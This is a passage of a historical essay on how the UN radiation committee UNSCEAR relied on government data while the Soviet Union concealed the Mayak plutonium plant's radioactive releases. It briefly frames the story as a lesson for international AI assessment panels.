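# How international radiation assessment depended on what governments disclosed, and what this means for AI assessment panels

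## The UN radiation committee and the releases at Mayak

The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) estimates how much ionizing radiation people receive, where it comes from, and how it affects their health. Ionizing radiation can damage living tissue because it has enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms. The committee relies on governments for much of its data. For more than thirty years, the Soviet Union, one of its founding members, hid from it two large releases of radioactive waste from Mayak, a complex in the southern Urals that made plutonium for nuclear weapons. International expert panels that report on the capabilities and risks of AI systems now face a similar limit, because they get much of their information from the companies and governments concerned.

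### The committee

The UN General Assembly created UNSCEAR on 3 December 1955 through the resolution *Effects of atomic radiation*, which it adopted without a vote. Nuclear tests in the atmosphere were then spreading radioactive debris, or fallout, around the world, and this was the committee's main subject when it first met in March 1956. According to *UNSCEAR*, a short history by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the committee's first two substantial reports, in 1958 and 1962, provided the scientific basis for the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In 1973 the Assembly widened the committee's task to cover the risks of ionizing radiation from all sources, including medical scans, radon seeping from rock, power stations and accidents.

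The committee's members are states, and each sends a delegation of scientists. According to UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2024), there were fifteen at the start: Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Egypt, France, India, Japan, Mexico, Sweden, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. These included all three countries that had nuclear weapons in 1955, so any question about their plutonium plants had to be put to a member. The Assembly has since raised the number of members to 31, and Russia holds the Soviet seat.

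A small secretariat in Vienna, linked to the UN Environment Programme, organises the yearly session and manages the drafts. It is short of staff. In October 2025 the EU told a General Assembly committee that it was important to finish recruiting for the secretariat's fixed-term posts. Experts lent by states and international organisations do the scientific work. The UN Information Service (2024) reported that about 180 scientists from 30 member states and 10 international organisations attended the May 2024 session.

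UNSCEAR began its latest study of public exposure in 2020. An expert group of 57 people from 20 member states, with observers from four international organisations, reviewed data submitted by governments, literature published since 2007, and data from eight regional and international organisations. The full committee then discussed the draft and approved it in May 2024. By December 2023, 61 states had submitted data, under a third of the UN's membership. The committee has a network of 112 national contact persons to help with data submission. In the same report, UNSCEAR again stressed that states need to provide data for its assessments to be comprehensive.

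UNSCEAR can do little more than stress the need, because it has no inspectors and no right to enter a plant or demand its records. The General Assembly does not compel states to provide data either. In a resolution of December 1991, the UN General Assembly (1992) invited them to provide further data on doses, effects and risks. The committee also does not set safety standards or make recommendations about nuclear testing. Other agencies write the standards, notably the International Basic Safety Standards, which the IAEA issues together with the World Health Organization, the International Labour Organization and others. Those agencies use UNSCEAR's findings as their scientific basis, and national law often follows the standards. A gap in what the committee knows can therefore affect both international standards and national law.

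### From a release to a dose

Radiation assessment needs one unit for the radioactive material released and another for its effect on people. The becquerel (Bq) measures the material, and one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. The unit is so small that large releases are given in petabecquerels (PBq), or 10^15 Bq. Soviet records and older Western ones use the curie, which is 37 billion becquerels. Some thresholds below look odd because they were converted from curies. A limit of 3.7 kilobecquerels per square metre, for instance, is a tenth of a curie per square kilometre.

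The sievert (Sv) measures the dose to a person, weighted for the harm that different kinds of radiation do and for the sensitivity of the organs they reach. Several sieverts within a short time can kill. Smaller doses raise the chance of cancer years later and are usually given in millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert. *Mayak Health Report* (Standring, Dowdall and Mehli, 2008), a study for the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority, reports that workers at Mayak's first reactor received an average of 936 mSv from external radiation in 1949.

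Collective dose is the sum of the doses received by everyone in a population, measured in man-sievert. It is 200 man-sievert if 1,000 people receive 0.2 sievert each, and also if 200,000 people receive 0.001 sievert each. Collective dose is useful for comparing the total exposure from different sources, but it doesn't show how much each person received, so a careful account also gives individual doses.

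Converting a release in becquerels into a dose in sieverts takes a chain of estimates. The first is the source term, which describes how much radioactive material escaped, which substances it contained, and when it escaped. Composition matters because the substances behave differently. Zirconium-95 loses half its activity in about two months, while strontium-90 takes about 29 years and lodges in bone because it chemically resembles calcium. The assessor uses the source term to estimate how much material reached the water, soil and food, then how much people were exposed to by drinking the water, standing on the soil or eating the food, and finally the dose they received.

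A modern calculation for the Mayak area shows the later links of this chain. In *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, an annex to its 2000 report, UNSCEAR gave the average local diet as 0.7 kg of milk a day, 0.57 kg of potatoes, 0.36 kg of bread, 0.14 kg of meat, and smaller amounts of vegetables, fish, mushrooms and berries. It combined these quantities with the concentrations of radioactive substances in each food and arrived at 100 microsieverts (millionths of a sievert) a year from eating. Radiation from outside the body added 10. For the 320,000 people around the complex, that comes to:

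320,000 × 0.00011 Sv ≈ 35 man-sievert a year

In 1993–1996, investigators did not need a source term because they could sample the milk and weigh the potatoes that people ate. In 1951, someone outside the country had no access to the discharge records or the food.

### The Techa River, 1949–1956

Construction at Mayak began in May 1946, near the town of Kyshtym in the Chelyabinsk region. The first reactor started in June 1948, and by August 1949 the complex was producing weapons-grade plutonium. To make plutonium, a reactor converts part of its uranium fuel, and a chemical plant then dissolves the fuel to extract the plutonium. This extraction, called reprocessing, leaves a highly radioactive liquid containing fragments of split uranium atoms. In its first years, Mayak released much of this liquid into the nearest river. In its 2000 annex, UNSCEAR attributes the high exposures around weapons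 plants generally in that period to pressure to meet production schedules and a lack of strict controls on waste.

The Techa flows through a series of rivers into the Ob and then the Kara Sea. Mayak released about 100 PBq into the Techa between 1949 and 1956, including 95 PBq in 1950 and 1951. Standring and colleagues report that ruthenium isotopes and rare earths made up over half of the total activity. The releases also included about 12 PBq of strontium-90 and 13 PBq of caesium-137, both of which have half-lives of about 30 years.

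Forty-one villages stood along the Techa River below the plant, most of them with fewer than 500 inhabitants. Their combined population was about 23,500, mainly Russians, with a large minority of Tatars and Bashkirs. The villagers drank the river water, fished, washed and bathed in it, kept ducks and geese on it, and used it to water their cattle and irrigate their gardens. Each of these uses was a way for radioactive material to enter the body, directly or through food. In April and May 1951, when discharges were near their height, a heavy flood spread the contamination over the meadows where the villagers grazed livestock and cut hay. After that, the ground irradiated anyone who worked on it, and radioactive material from the grass and hay passed into the cattle's milk and meat.

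UNSCEAR estimates that the most exposed population received a collective dose of 6,200 man-sievert from 1949 to 1956. If that population is roughly the 28,000 riverside residents whom other researchers have counted, the average dose was a little over 200 mSv. This average is not very informative, because mean doses in the settlements that the authorities later evacuated ranged from 35 mSv to 1,700 mSv.

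The authorities put the first restrictions on the upper river in 1951. They dug wells, laid pipes and built dams to hold back the contaminated water and sediment. Between 1953 and around 1960 they moved about 7,500 people out of some twenty settlements, all within 78 km of the discharge point. In 1956 they fenced off the worst of the flood plain and extended the restrictions downstream, and external doses fell. Standring and colleagues judge that the evacuation had only a limited effect, because the villagers had already received most of their dose. Nearly all the radioactivity had entered the river by November 1951, more than a year before the resettlement began.

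Other villages stayed where they were. The largest near the plant is Muslyumovo, 47 km downstream of the industrial reservoirs, which had 2,550 inhabitants in 1995. In the summer of 2004, strontium-90 in the river water there still averaged six times the level at which Russian rules call for intervention. Drinking the water, fishing and bathing were still banned in parts of the valley, but no one visibly enforced the bans, and local people continued to use the river to some extent.

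As well as discharging waste into the river, Mayak released radioactive gases from its chimneys, chiefly iodine-131. The largest of these emissions also came between 1949 and 1956. Iodine-131 concentrates in the thyroid gland, where it can give a substantial dose, but its half-life is eight days, so a later survey can find almost no trace of it.

### The tank explosion of 29 September 1957

After the worst of the river dumping, Mayak kept its most radioactive liquid waste in storage tanks. Radioactive decay heats this waste, so it needs constant cooling. On 29 September 1957 the cooling system of one tank failed, and chemicals in the waste reacted and caused a non-nuclear explosion. The event is known as the Kyshtym accident, after the nearby town.

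The two figures in use for the size of the release are compatible. About 740 PBq left the tank, but some 90 per cent of that came down in the immediate vicinity. The remaining 74 PBq or so rose to perhaps a kilometre and drifted north-north-east across the Chelyabinsk, Sverdlovsk and Tyumen regions. UNSCEAR uses this off-site figure. The material settled on a strip of land roughly 300 km long and 30 to 50 km wide, called the East Urals Radioactive Trace.

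Most of the activity came from short-lived cerium-144 and zirconium-95, so radiation levels in the trace fell steeply over the first few years. Strontium-90 was the lasting hazard, so maps of the trace are based on strontium-90 levels. UNSCEAR's 2000 annex reports that 23,000 km² had more than 3.7 kBq of strontium-90 per square metre, and that 273,000 people lived there in 1957. Standring and colleagues give 15,000 to 20,000 km² for the same threshold and nearly the same number of people. The two sources probably disagree about where the faint outer edge lay, since the threshold is only about twice the level that bomb-test fallout had left everywhere.

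Closer in, some 10,000 people lived where strontium-90 exceeded 74 kBq per square metre, and 2,100 of them where it exceeded 3,700, a thousand times the level at the outer limit. The authorities used the 74 kBq level to decide who had to leave. They moved people from the most heavily contaminated places within seven to ten days and the rest over the next eighteen months. Those still waiting lived on contaminated ground and ate local food, the two main routes of exposure. Officials also destroyed some food and fodder, closed lakes to fishing and drinking, and made the state farms change what they produced.

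Standring and colleagues cite a collective dose of 1,300 man-sievert for the 10,200 people whom the authorities moved and 4,500 man-sievert for everyone who remained in the trace. That is an average of about 130 mSv for the first group and, if the remaining population is taken as 260,000, about 17 mSv for the second. Most of the collective dose thus fell on people who never had to leave home and whose individual doses were fairly low. Harm of that kind is hard to see in any one village, so recognizing it takes a survey of the whole trace or a good estimate of the release.

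### Lake Karachay, 1967

Mayak also poured liquid waste directly into Karachay, a small lake on the site. The water level dropped in 1967 and exposed part of the bed, and between 10 April and 15 May the wind picked up the dry sediment and carried it as far as 75 km. This release was small compared with the other two, at about 0.022 PBq, less than a three-thousandth of what the explosion had sent off-site ten years earlier. The radioactivity came mainly from caesium-137, along with strontium-90 and cerium-144.

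About 40,000 people lived in the affected area, which UNSCEAR puts at 2,700 km². Much of this land already lay within the 1957 trace, so the same people received a second dose, again from the ground and from local food. The new doses were considerably lower. Standring and colleagues give an average of 13 mSv from external radiation for the 4,800 people nearest the lake and 7 mSv for those farther away. Mayak's managers afterwards began filling in the lake, which shrank from 0.5 km² in 1962 to 0.15 km² by 1994.

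### What reached the committee

The heaviest dumping into the Techa came before UNSCEAR existed. When the tank exploded, the committee had been meeting for a year and a half and included Soviet scientists. It was working on its first major report, on radiation in the human environment.

UNSCEAR could study fallout from weapons tests without much help from the states responsible, because strontium-90 from the tests came down over most of the world and scientists in many countries measured it. Mayak's waste mostly stayed near its source, in river mud, pasture and the bones of villagers inside the Soviet Union, and the people who had measured it worked for the Soviet state. UNSCEAR could not inspect the site, so it relied largely on what the Soviet government disclosed. It published its first information on exposures from plants making weapons material in 1993, thirty-six years after the explosion.

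## Government submissions: what states agreed to report and what the Soviet Union left out

The General Assembly made UNSCEAR dependent on governments when it designed the committee in 1955. Delegates argued at length that autumn about which governments could take part, but gave much less attention to what a government had to report.

### The terms of resolution 913 (X)

In the preamble to the founding resolution, 913 (X), the General Assembly described its subject broadly as the effects of ionizing radiation "upon man and his environment" and stated its belief that all available scientific data should be distributed as widely as possible. V. K. Krishna Menon, the Indian delegate, told the UN General Assembly's *550th Plenary Meeting* (1955) that states had chosen the phrase "man and his environment" so as not to exclude plants and animals. The subject therefore plainly included a contaminated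 river in the Urals and the cattle that drank from it.

The instructions that follow are narrower. Under paragraph 2 (a), the committee was to "receive and assemble" information on radiation levels and the effects of radiation on people and their surroundings. This information was to come from member states of the UN or of its specialized agencies, which are linked bodies such as the World Health Organization. The committee also had to report every year and draw up a summary, in which it could point out research projects that might need further study. In another clause, addressed to the states themselves, the Assembly "calls upon all concerned to co-operate in making available reports and studies", along with the radiological data they had collected.

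The words "receive" and "calls upon" made reporting voluntary, so a government that measured its rivers and kept the results to itself broke no obligation.

Governments also chose the scientists. James Wadsworth of the United States reminded the Assembly that the committee would be a governmental body, whose scientists the member governments would designate. The Assembly's budget committee had agreed to pay for the members' travel and subsistence, at an estimated cost of $43,000, and Wadsworth feared that this would make the scientists look like independent advisers. A month earlier, at the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 780th Meeting* (1955), where all member states discuss security questions, the Brazilian delegate had argued that appointing countries instead of individuals would let the new body draw on all the resources of each country. The arrangement also left each country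 to decide which resources to offer.

### Which governments could send data

India wanted the committee to be able to use any information "furnished to it", whether or not it came from a member state. Menon said at the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 777th Meeting* (1955) that it made no difference whether a state in the strict sense supplied the material, since a territory could also supply it. Two days later he objected that the draft would not let the committee's members even look at information from other sources.

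The Soviet Union and Poland supported him. Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet delegate, argued that radiation did not stop at national borders and that scientists from every country should study it. He also wanted Romania and the People's Republic of China, neither of which was then in the UN, to have seats on the committee. Without China, he said, the committee would have no information on the effects of radiation in a vast area of the world.

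The British and American delegates opposed the change because of the dispute over who should represent China. Pierson Dixon of the United Kingdom said a UN inquiry had to respect the UN's decisions on representation, and Wadsworth objected that the amendments would reopen political questions the Assembly had already settled. On 3 December, the plenary rejected India's amendment on sources by 28 votes to 21, with 8 abstentions. It also rejected, by 30 votes to 22, a second Indian amendment, which would have removed a similar limit on who received the committee's documents.

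India's wording would have allowed data from more places, and perhaps from people outside government, but it would not have obliged anyone to send data. The Soviet Union held the data on Mayak and was already a member of both the UN and the committee, so it could argue for the widest possible sources without exposing anything of its own.

Delegates also disagreed about the number of seats. The sponsors had proposed eleven, which Dixon thought the best size for efficient work. Twenty Latin American countries asked for four more and got them. Menon, who wanted a wider membership, suggested that countries without a stake in the matter might be the best judges of the facts, though he did not accuse Soviet or American scientists of bias. Even if he was right, scientists from those countries could judge only the information they were sent.

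### Bombs, reactors and the plants in between

The debate also affected how states thought about reporting. The delegates mostly discussed two sources of man-made radiation, weapons tests and the peaceful use of atomic energy. Kuznetsov wanted the resolution to treat them differently. Dixon replied that a genetic mutation mattered just as much whether it came from fallout or from a peaceful reactor. Kuznetsov called explosions the chief source of radioactivity and said that radiation from peaceful uses was easy to control, comparing the two to a hurricane and a fan. The Polish delegate had also said that radiation from laboratories and industrial plants was easy to control.

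By then Mayak had done nearly all its dumping in the Techa. Neither category fitted a plutonium plant, which makes material for weapons but releases its waste through pipes and chimneys, as a civil plant does. Dixon's principle that the source should not matter would have covered such a plant, but the division of work that some states later proposed would not have. In December 1958, at the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1011th Meeting* (1958), South Africa's delegate suggested that the IAEA should take the lead on radiation from peaceful sources, while UNSCEAR dealt with fallout from military uses. It is unclear which body would have been responsible for the waste from a weapons factory.

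### Checking what a state had sent

India also proposed that the committee collectively evaluate the reports it received. Dixon opposed this too, arguing that it was extraordinarily difficult to get even one country's geneticists to agree. He thought that the first task was to obtain the facts, and that the committee itself could judge how useful each report was from a strictly scientific standpoint. Under those terms, the committee could only set aside a poor report or ask for more research.

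The Philippine delegate, Carlos Romulo, suggested a UN monitoring service with its own posts in places where the national reports left gaps. States would offer land and facilities, which he thought would limit their sovereignty only slightly. He also asked the nuclear powers to consider inviting the committee to watch their bomb tests, on a reciprocal basis. For the sake of harmony, his delegation did not put the monitoring service to a vote, but he noted that the scientists could recommend one later if they found gaps.

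The idea came back in 1958, when the UN Secretary-General suggested ways of widening the committee's work. Valerian Zorin, speaking for the Soviet Union, opposed both an international monitoring service and an international laboratory, saying they would distract the committee from its main tasks and duplicate the work of other organisations. The tank at Mayak had exploded fourteen months earlier, so the Soviet government had an obvious interest in keeping foreign monitors out. That doesn't prove this was Zorin's reason, since France and South Africa also objected that new functions for the committee would cause duplication. A UN monitoring post would have found the contamination only if the Soviet government had allowed one in the right part of the Urals.

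### From submission to agreed text

A few countries supplied most of the data for the first report. The American delegate told the UN General Assembly in 1958 that about 20 per cent of the reports and scientific papers had come from the United States. He said it had also helped set up 94 monitoring facilities in fourteen countries and analysed some 25,000 samples. India's delegate called the main data fairly extensive but "grossly inadequate" for calculating world averages. He noted that countries had reported quite different values for strontium-90 in the northern latitudes where it mostly fell, and asked for more measurements to resolve the differences.

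UNSCEAR described its procedure in the introduction to its *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic* (1977). Governments and international agencies submitted technical reports, which a small scientific staff and consultants appointed by the Secretary-General reviewed together with the published literature. The secretariat prepared working papers on subjects the committee had chosen, and groups of specialists from the national delegations went through them. That took four yearly sessions for the 1977 report. The committee as a whole took responsibility for the result, which consisted of a short main text for the Assembly and long scientific annexes, which UNSCEAR considered more important.

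States could disagree with a draft, as the Soviet delegation did in 1958 over paragraph 54 of the last chapter, which dealt with stopping contamination from bomb tests. The majority adopted milder wording, and the Soviet text appeared in a footnote. The Swedish delegate, Rolf Sievert, told the Assembly that the dispute was mainly about the committee's terms of reference and that the members had been unanimous on the science.

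This kind of scrutiny can only test what is in the draft. Delegations from fifteen countries could notice that two strontium figures disagreed, or that a sentence claimed too much, but no working paper mentioned the Techa, so they had no figure for it to question. By 1977 the committee had at least moved beyond the narrow wording of 1955 by supplementing the official reports with scientific literature and unpublished communications from individual scientists. It stopped accepting reports for the 1977 edition on 22 April of that year, a few months after the émigré biologist Zhores Medvedev had publicly alleged a nuclear disaster in the Urals.

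### What the Soviet Union sent

The Soviet Union was an active contributor to UNSCEAR's first report. The Committee's 22-page *List of reports submitted to the Committee* (1958) includes Soviet papers on many of the questions that a doctor or farm adviser on the Techa would have needed to answer. One described how crops take up fission products, the fragments of split uranium and plutonium atoms. In plants grown in water, most of the strontium and caesium went into the parts above ground, while zirconium, ruthenium and cerium largely stayed in the roots. Plants took up much less from soil than from water. Another paper traced caesium and strontium through cows into their milk. Others covered bone tumours caused by strontium-90 and the condition of monkeys two years after irradiation.

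Mayak had released these same elements, but they also occur in bomb fallout, which was reason enough to study them, so the papers did not reveal the Mayak releases. The papers show that Soviet scientists could tell the committee a good deal about how strontium passes from soil to crop to bone without naming any place where people were eating contaminated food.

One Soviet submission did contain measurements from named places. It reported that strontium-90 had built up in the soil of certain towns, such as Adler on the Black Sea, to at least 30 millicuries per square kilometre (about 1.1 kBq per square metre) over 1954 and 1955. The Soviet scientists attributed this to both American and Soviet bombs. The Soviet government was thus willing to report contamination from its own weapons tests, which other countries could detect anyway.

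Another paper set out a research programme on people and environments exposed to ten or a hundred times the natural background. The Techa villagers would have suited such a study, because their average dose, spread over about seven years, comes to roughly 30 mSv a year, compared with a natural background of usually 2 or 3.

Foreign readers could easily have attributed gaps in the Soviet work, such as a missing survey, to backward science rather than concealment. According to the CIA's *Soviet Research on Radiological Safety*, Soviet publishing in radiobiology began to grow rapidly only in 1955–56, and its quality was mediocre until 1957–58. The agency judged that in early 1958 Soviet researchers were probably two or three years behind the West in many of their studies.

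### Thirty-nine days after the explosion

On 7 November 1957 the Soviet delegate Peive gave a long speech on strontium-90 at the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 895th Meeting* (1957). He traced its path from the soil through food to the bones, where it can cause tumours. He said that newborn babies had more than twice as much of it in their bones as adults, and that no dose was too small to cause mutations. He accused the American and British delegates of belittling the danger. His subject was fallout from weapons tests, and he did not mention the accident.

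Peive put the average deposit on the earth's surface at the end of 1956 at 12.7 millicuries per square kilometre, or about 0.47 kBq per square metre. When he spoke, about 10,000 people in the East Urals Radioactive Trace were living, or had until recently lived, on land with more than 74 kBq per square metre, over 150 times the average he was warning about. The minutes contain no evidence that he knew this. Most of what he told the delegates about strontium in food and bone applied far more strongly to the people in the trace.

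He was supporting a Czechoslovak proposal for a large scientific conference on radiation. Jules Moch of France thought it premature. Moch said a conference would be useful if governments were keeping results secret for military or technical reasons, but UNSCEAR's experts were exchanging material that was in no way secret. This was probably an accurate description of the material UNSCEAR had, since governments had selected it and had little reason to submit anything they classed as a military secret. But Moch took the openness of the exchange as a sign that nothing important was missing from it.

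### The reports from 1958 to 1988

According to *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, UNSCEAR's first information on exposures from plants that made weapons material came in 1993, so its reports of 1958, 1962, 1977, 1982 and 1988 contained no such information.

The 1958 and 1962 reports came out while fallout was the committee's main concern. UNSCEAR's *List of reports submitted to the Committee* (1962), compiled for the second report, runs to 16 pages. By 1977 the scope was much wider. The contents page of that year's UNSCEAR report has headings for natural sources, nuclear explosions, power generation, medical uses and radiation-emitting consumer products, but none for weapons plants. The omission is odd, because the committee was by then assessing civil nuclear power, and the military fuel cycle goes through much the same stages, from uranium mining to reprocessing,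 where most releases are likely to happen. A reader of the contents page could have noticed a gap in the coverage of plutonium-producing countries generally, but could not have told from it how bad things had been in the Urals.

The 1982 report fully assessed the collective dose from atmospheric tests. In 1988 UNSCEAR assessed the accident at Chernobyl, the Soviet power station where a reactor had exploded two years before. It estimated doses across the northern hemisphere and described the injuries of workers and firefighters at the site. The Soviet government was now giving the committee medical details about Chernobyl, but it still left out the 1957 nuclear disaster.

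The silence also limited what the committee could learn about harm. UNSCEAR wrote in 1977 that the only secure basis for estimating risk to people was surveys of populations whose doses were known and whose health had been adequately studied. For most kinds of harm, this could take decades. The most important evidence came from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whom doctors had followed for almost thirty years. The committee also used data on uranium miners and on Pacific islanders exposed to a 1954 bomb test. Most of the evidence concerned doses much higher than the public usually receives, so UNSCEAR had to infer the effects of low doses from the effects of high ones. Mayak's doctors had been examining its workers since 1948, and thousands of people along the Techa had received their doses gradually over several years. Data on both groups would have been directly relevant to inferring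 the effects of low doses, the committee's hardest problem, though someone would first have had to work out how much radiation these people had received.

### Secrecy inside the country

Mayak's workers lived beside the complex in a closed city, now called Ozyorsk. Its official names, Chelyabinsk-40 and later Chelyabinsk-65, made it look like a postal district of the provincial capital, some 70 km away. Soviet public maps did not show it, and outsiders needed permission to enter. The city had its own specialised hospital. From 1948 to 1954 doctors examined each worker every three months, with blood counts and periodic bone marrow samples, and after that they did so less often. The Soviet state therefore had ample information about what radiation was doing to Mayak's staff, but it kept the medical files secret.

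People outside the fence learned very little. Officials on the Techa forbade villagers to use the river and moved some of them away without explaining that the water was radioactive. A week after the explosion in 1957, a Chelyabinsk newspaper told readers that the strange glow in the sky had been the northern lights. Doctors who later examined the villagers weren't allowed to tell them that radiation might have made them ill. Patients who didn't know the possible cause couldn't complain about it, and country doctors without clearance had nothing to publish. As a result, news of the contamination mostly didn't spread in the usual way, from local people to the national press and then to foreign scientists.

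Such secrecy could also keep Soviet diplomats and many Soviet scientists ignorant, so not everyone who spoke for the country at the UN was necessarily lying. The minutes do not establish what Kuznetsov, Peive or Zorin knew.

Angelina Guskova, a physician who had studied Mayak's workers, later supervised the appendix on the injured at Chernobyl in UNSCEAR's 1988 report. UNSCEAR therefore had a contributor with direct knowledge of heavy exposures at a weapons plant five years before it published anything about such plants. Her experience at Mayak was probably one reason she was qualified to write about Chernobyl. Her foreign colleagues may not have known what she knew, and she may not have been free to tell them. The committee asked for her expertise on a disaster that the Soviet government had already acknowledged, and it had no procedure for asking an expert what else her government was withholding.

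### Submissions today

Governments still supply much of UNSCEAR's data. When a state sends nothing, as most did for the latest study of public exposure, the committee knows that country's data are missing and can allow for that. Gaps in the data that states do send are harder to allow for. The Soviet Union of 1958 submitted a lot of data but left out Mayak. A modern survey would have counted it as a state that responded, so a higher response rate would not have revealed the omission.

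The data can also be old by the time they are published. UNSCEAR (2008) told the General Assembly it was disappointed that the first volume of a report approved in 2006 had come out only in July 2008, and that the second was unlikely to appear before December. Member states and some organisations were relying on the information. The committee had planned to publish five further annexes by 2005 but was still approving them in 2008.

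Those annexes belong to the 2008 report, in which the committee warned that some kinds of accident are underreported. An honest national submission can still omit an accident, because a hospital that gives a patient the wrong dose, or a factory that loses a radioactive source, may never tell its government. The report's first volume, UNSCEAR's *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2010), also carries a notice that a correction to the section on exposures in accidents was in preparation.

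## Measurements made outside the country

When contamination crosses a border, foreign scientists can measure it even if the government responsible has reported nothing. UNSCEAR's estimate of the dose from atmospheric nuclear tests depends mainly on such measurements, and the details that governments later published about their tests were consistent with it. The monitoring stations that made these measurements did not reveal what was happening at Mayak.

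### Working back from strontium to bombs

An assessor can estimate fallout doses from the number of bombs, the power of each and where the wind took the debris, but governments kept much of this information secret during the tests. UNSCEAR instead started with the strontium-90 that came down, using the monitoring networks described in its 2000 annex, *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*. From 1952 to 1959, an American laboratory ran more than a hundred stations in many countries that caught falling dust on gummed film. American and British laboratories also ran worldwide networks that collected rain and snow, and their results were similar. Analysts averaged the readings within each band of latitude, multiplied each average by the band's area and added the results to get a total of 604 PBq of strontium-90.

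From this total one can work out how much fission the tests involved. Nuclear weapons get their energy by splitting heavy atoms (fission) and, in hydrogen bombs, also by fusing light ones, but only fission makes strontium-90. One megaton of fission, which releases as much energy as a million tonnes of TNT, splits about 1.45 × 10^26 atoms. Roughly 3.5 per cent of the splits produce an atom of strontium-90, and each of those atoms has a chance of about 7.6 × 10^-10 of decaying in any given second. A megaton of fission therefore makes:

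1.45 × 10^26 × 0.035 × 7.6 × 10^-10 ≈ 3.9 × 10^15 Bq, or 3.9 PBq

Dividing the measured deposit by this amount gives the fission yield behind it:

604 PBq ÷ 3.9 PBq per megaton ≈ 155 megatons

The strontium spent a little over a year in the air on average, and 2 to 3 per cent of it decayed before it landed. Adding back the decayed strontium implies that the tests dispersed the products of about 160 megatons of fission around the world.

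In the years before the 2000 report, the United States, Russia, Britain and France published lists of their atmospheric tests, with the date, place, type and total power of each explosion. This allowed UNSCEAR to do the calculation from the other end. It estimated that all the tests together had a fission yield of 189 megatons, and that the debris from about 29 megatons had come down near the test sites or within a few thousand kilometres of them. That leaves:

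189 − 29 = 160 megatons

Earlier estimates of the bombs' yields had fitted the strontium measurements much less well. They had put the widely dispersed part alone at 189 megatons, coincidentally the same as the new total, while the strontium measurements indicated 155. The measurements of strontium in rain had therefore been more accurate than the early yield estimates.

The match is partly luck, however. Governments mostly published the total power of each explosion without saying how much of it came from fission, so UNSCEAR had to assume the shares. It counted tests below 0.1 megaton as all fission, most tests between 0.5 and 5 megatons as half, and the largest as a third. It called these assumptions "somewhat arbitrary" and asked for more information, particularly on the Soviet tests. The Soviet Union did disclose that the largest test, 50 megatons in 1961, was only 3 per cent fission,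 or 1.5 megatons. Under the one-third rule it would have counted as more than 16 megatons, and the two totals would no longer have matched. The comparison also tests only the sum, so an overestimate for one country could have cancelled an underestimate for another.

### The tests UNSCEAR had not counted

In 1993 UNSCEAR raised its count of atmospheric tests from 423 to 520, and by 2000 the count was 543, so its old list had left out more than a fifth of the tests. In its 2000 annex, the committee nevertheless called its earlier totals for the world's collective dose "complete and still valid".

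The totals held up because UNSCEAR had not used the number of tests to calculate them. It had calculated the doses from the strontium-90 on the ground, and added the other radioactive substances by estimating their ratios to strontium and, where it had measurements, to zirconium-95. The rain samples already contained fallout from tests the committee didn't know about. The missing tests were probably also small, since UNSCEAR's estimate of the total yield fell while its count of tests rose, and explosions above one megaton accounted for over 90 per cent of the fission.

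The disclosures did help with questions that the strontium readings could not settle. About 90 per cent of the strontium-90 came down through the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where it had months to spread. For the short-lived iodine-131 the figure was under 5 per cent, because most of what rose that high decayed before it could fall. A worldwide average for strontium is therefore a poor guide to the iodine that fell on people near a test site. Knowing when and where each bomb went off helps in estimating their exposure, and exposure to short-lived substances generally.

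UNSCEAR's breakdown of fallout by country also depends on disclosure, because strontium-90 atoms from Soviet and American bombs are identical. UNSCEAR used a model that starts with the yields of individual tests to find that Soviet tests contributed the most strontium fallout in the northern hemisphere each year from 1959 to 1967. China's tests were an exception. They came late in the testing period and were far apart in time, so scientists could estimate their fission yields from samples of the stratosphere. UNSCEAR preferred those estimates to its own assumptions, despite some inconsistencies between them.

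### Why the same method missed Mayak

The fallout networks sampled air, rain and dust, so they missed waste that a plant poured into a river. *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (Soran and Stillman, 1982), written at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, estimated that the Techa, a small river, carried 95 to 130 cubic feet (about three or four cubic metres) of water per second. The Columbia, which cooled the American plutonium reactors at Hanford, carries about a thousand times as much. Soran and Stillman pointed out that contaminated water would stay in contact with the Techa's banks for much longer and contaminate the land beside it more easily. Any contamination that flowed downstream stayed within Soviet territory until it reached the Arctic coast.

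A worldwide total would not have revealed the release even if the waste had gone into the air. The Techa waste contained about 12 PBq of strontium-90, 2 per cent of what fell from weapons tests. It was dangerous because it was concentrated in one valley, and if spread over the whole globe it would have added very little to anyone's reading.

The 1957 explosion did produce a cloud, but a low one. Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin (1995), in *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident*, heated small samples of the salts that had dried out in the tank and measured the energy they gave off. They calculated that 30 tonnes of such salts could explode with the force of 2.4 to 4.1 tonnes of TNT, and estimated the height of the cloud with this formula, where W is the equivalent charge in tonnes:

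height in km = 0.85 × W^0.2

A charge of 4.1 tonnes gives a cloud height of 1.1 km. An explosion ten times as strong would have sent the cloud only about 1.6 times as high. UNSCEAR's atmospheric model puts the bottom of the stratosphere at 9 km at the latitude of the Urals. Large hydrogen bombs lifted their debris above that level, and it came down all over the world. The dust from Mayak stayed in the lowest layer of the atmosphere, and the serious contamination ended within about 300 km. The wind was blowing toward the north-north-east, where the next foreign coast is across the Arctic Ocean.

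Some of the finer dust probably travelled farther, but few instruments were placed where they could detect it. A hundred stations spread evenly over the globe would each have had to cover about five million square kilometres, more than two hundred times the area of the East Urals Radioactive Trace. The Philippines had suggested UN monitoring posts in 1955, but they did not exist.

A foreign station that did catch the dust would have had trouble recognizing it. Nuclear testing was at one of its peaks in 1957, and short-lived fallout was settling everywhere, mainly cerium-144, ruthenium-106 and zirconium-95. Cerium and zirconium also made up most of the Mayak cloud, so a chemist who found slightly more of them than usual on a filter that October would reasonably have blamed another Soviet bomb. The level of caesium might have distinguished the cloud, because bomb fallout contains about one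 and a half times as much caesium-137 as strontium-90, measured in becquerels, while the waste from the tank had abnormally little caesium. But this difference would have shown up only in a sample with enough Mayak dust to outweigh the fallout. Even after Medvedev's allegations in 1976, one proposed explanation for the contamination in the Urals was fallout from the Soviet test site on Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago.

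### Did any foreign station record the 1957 cloud?

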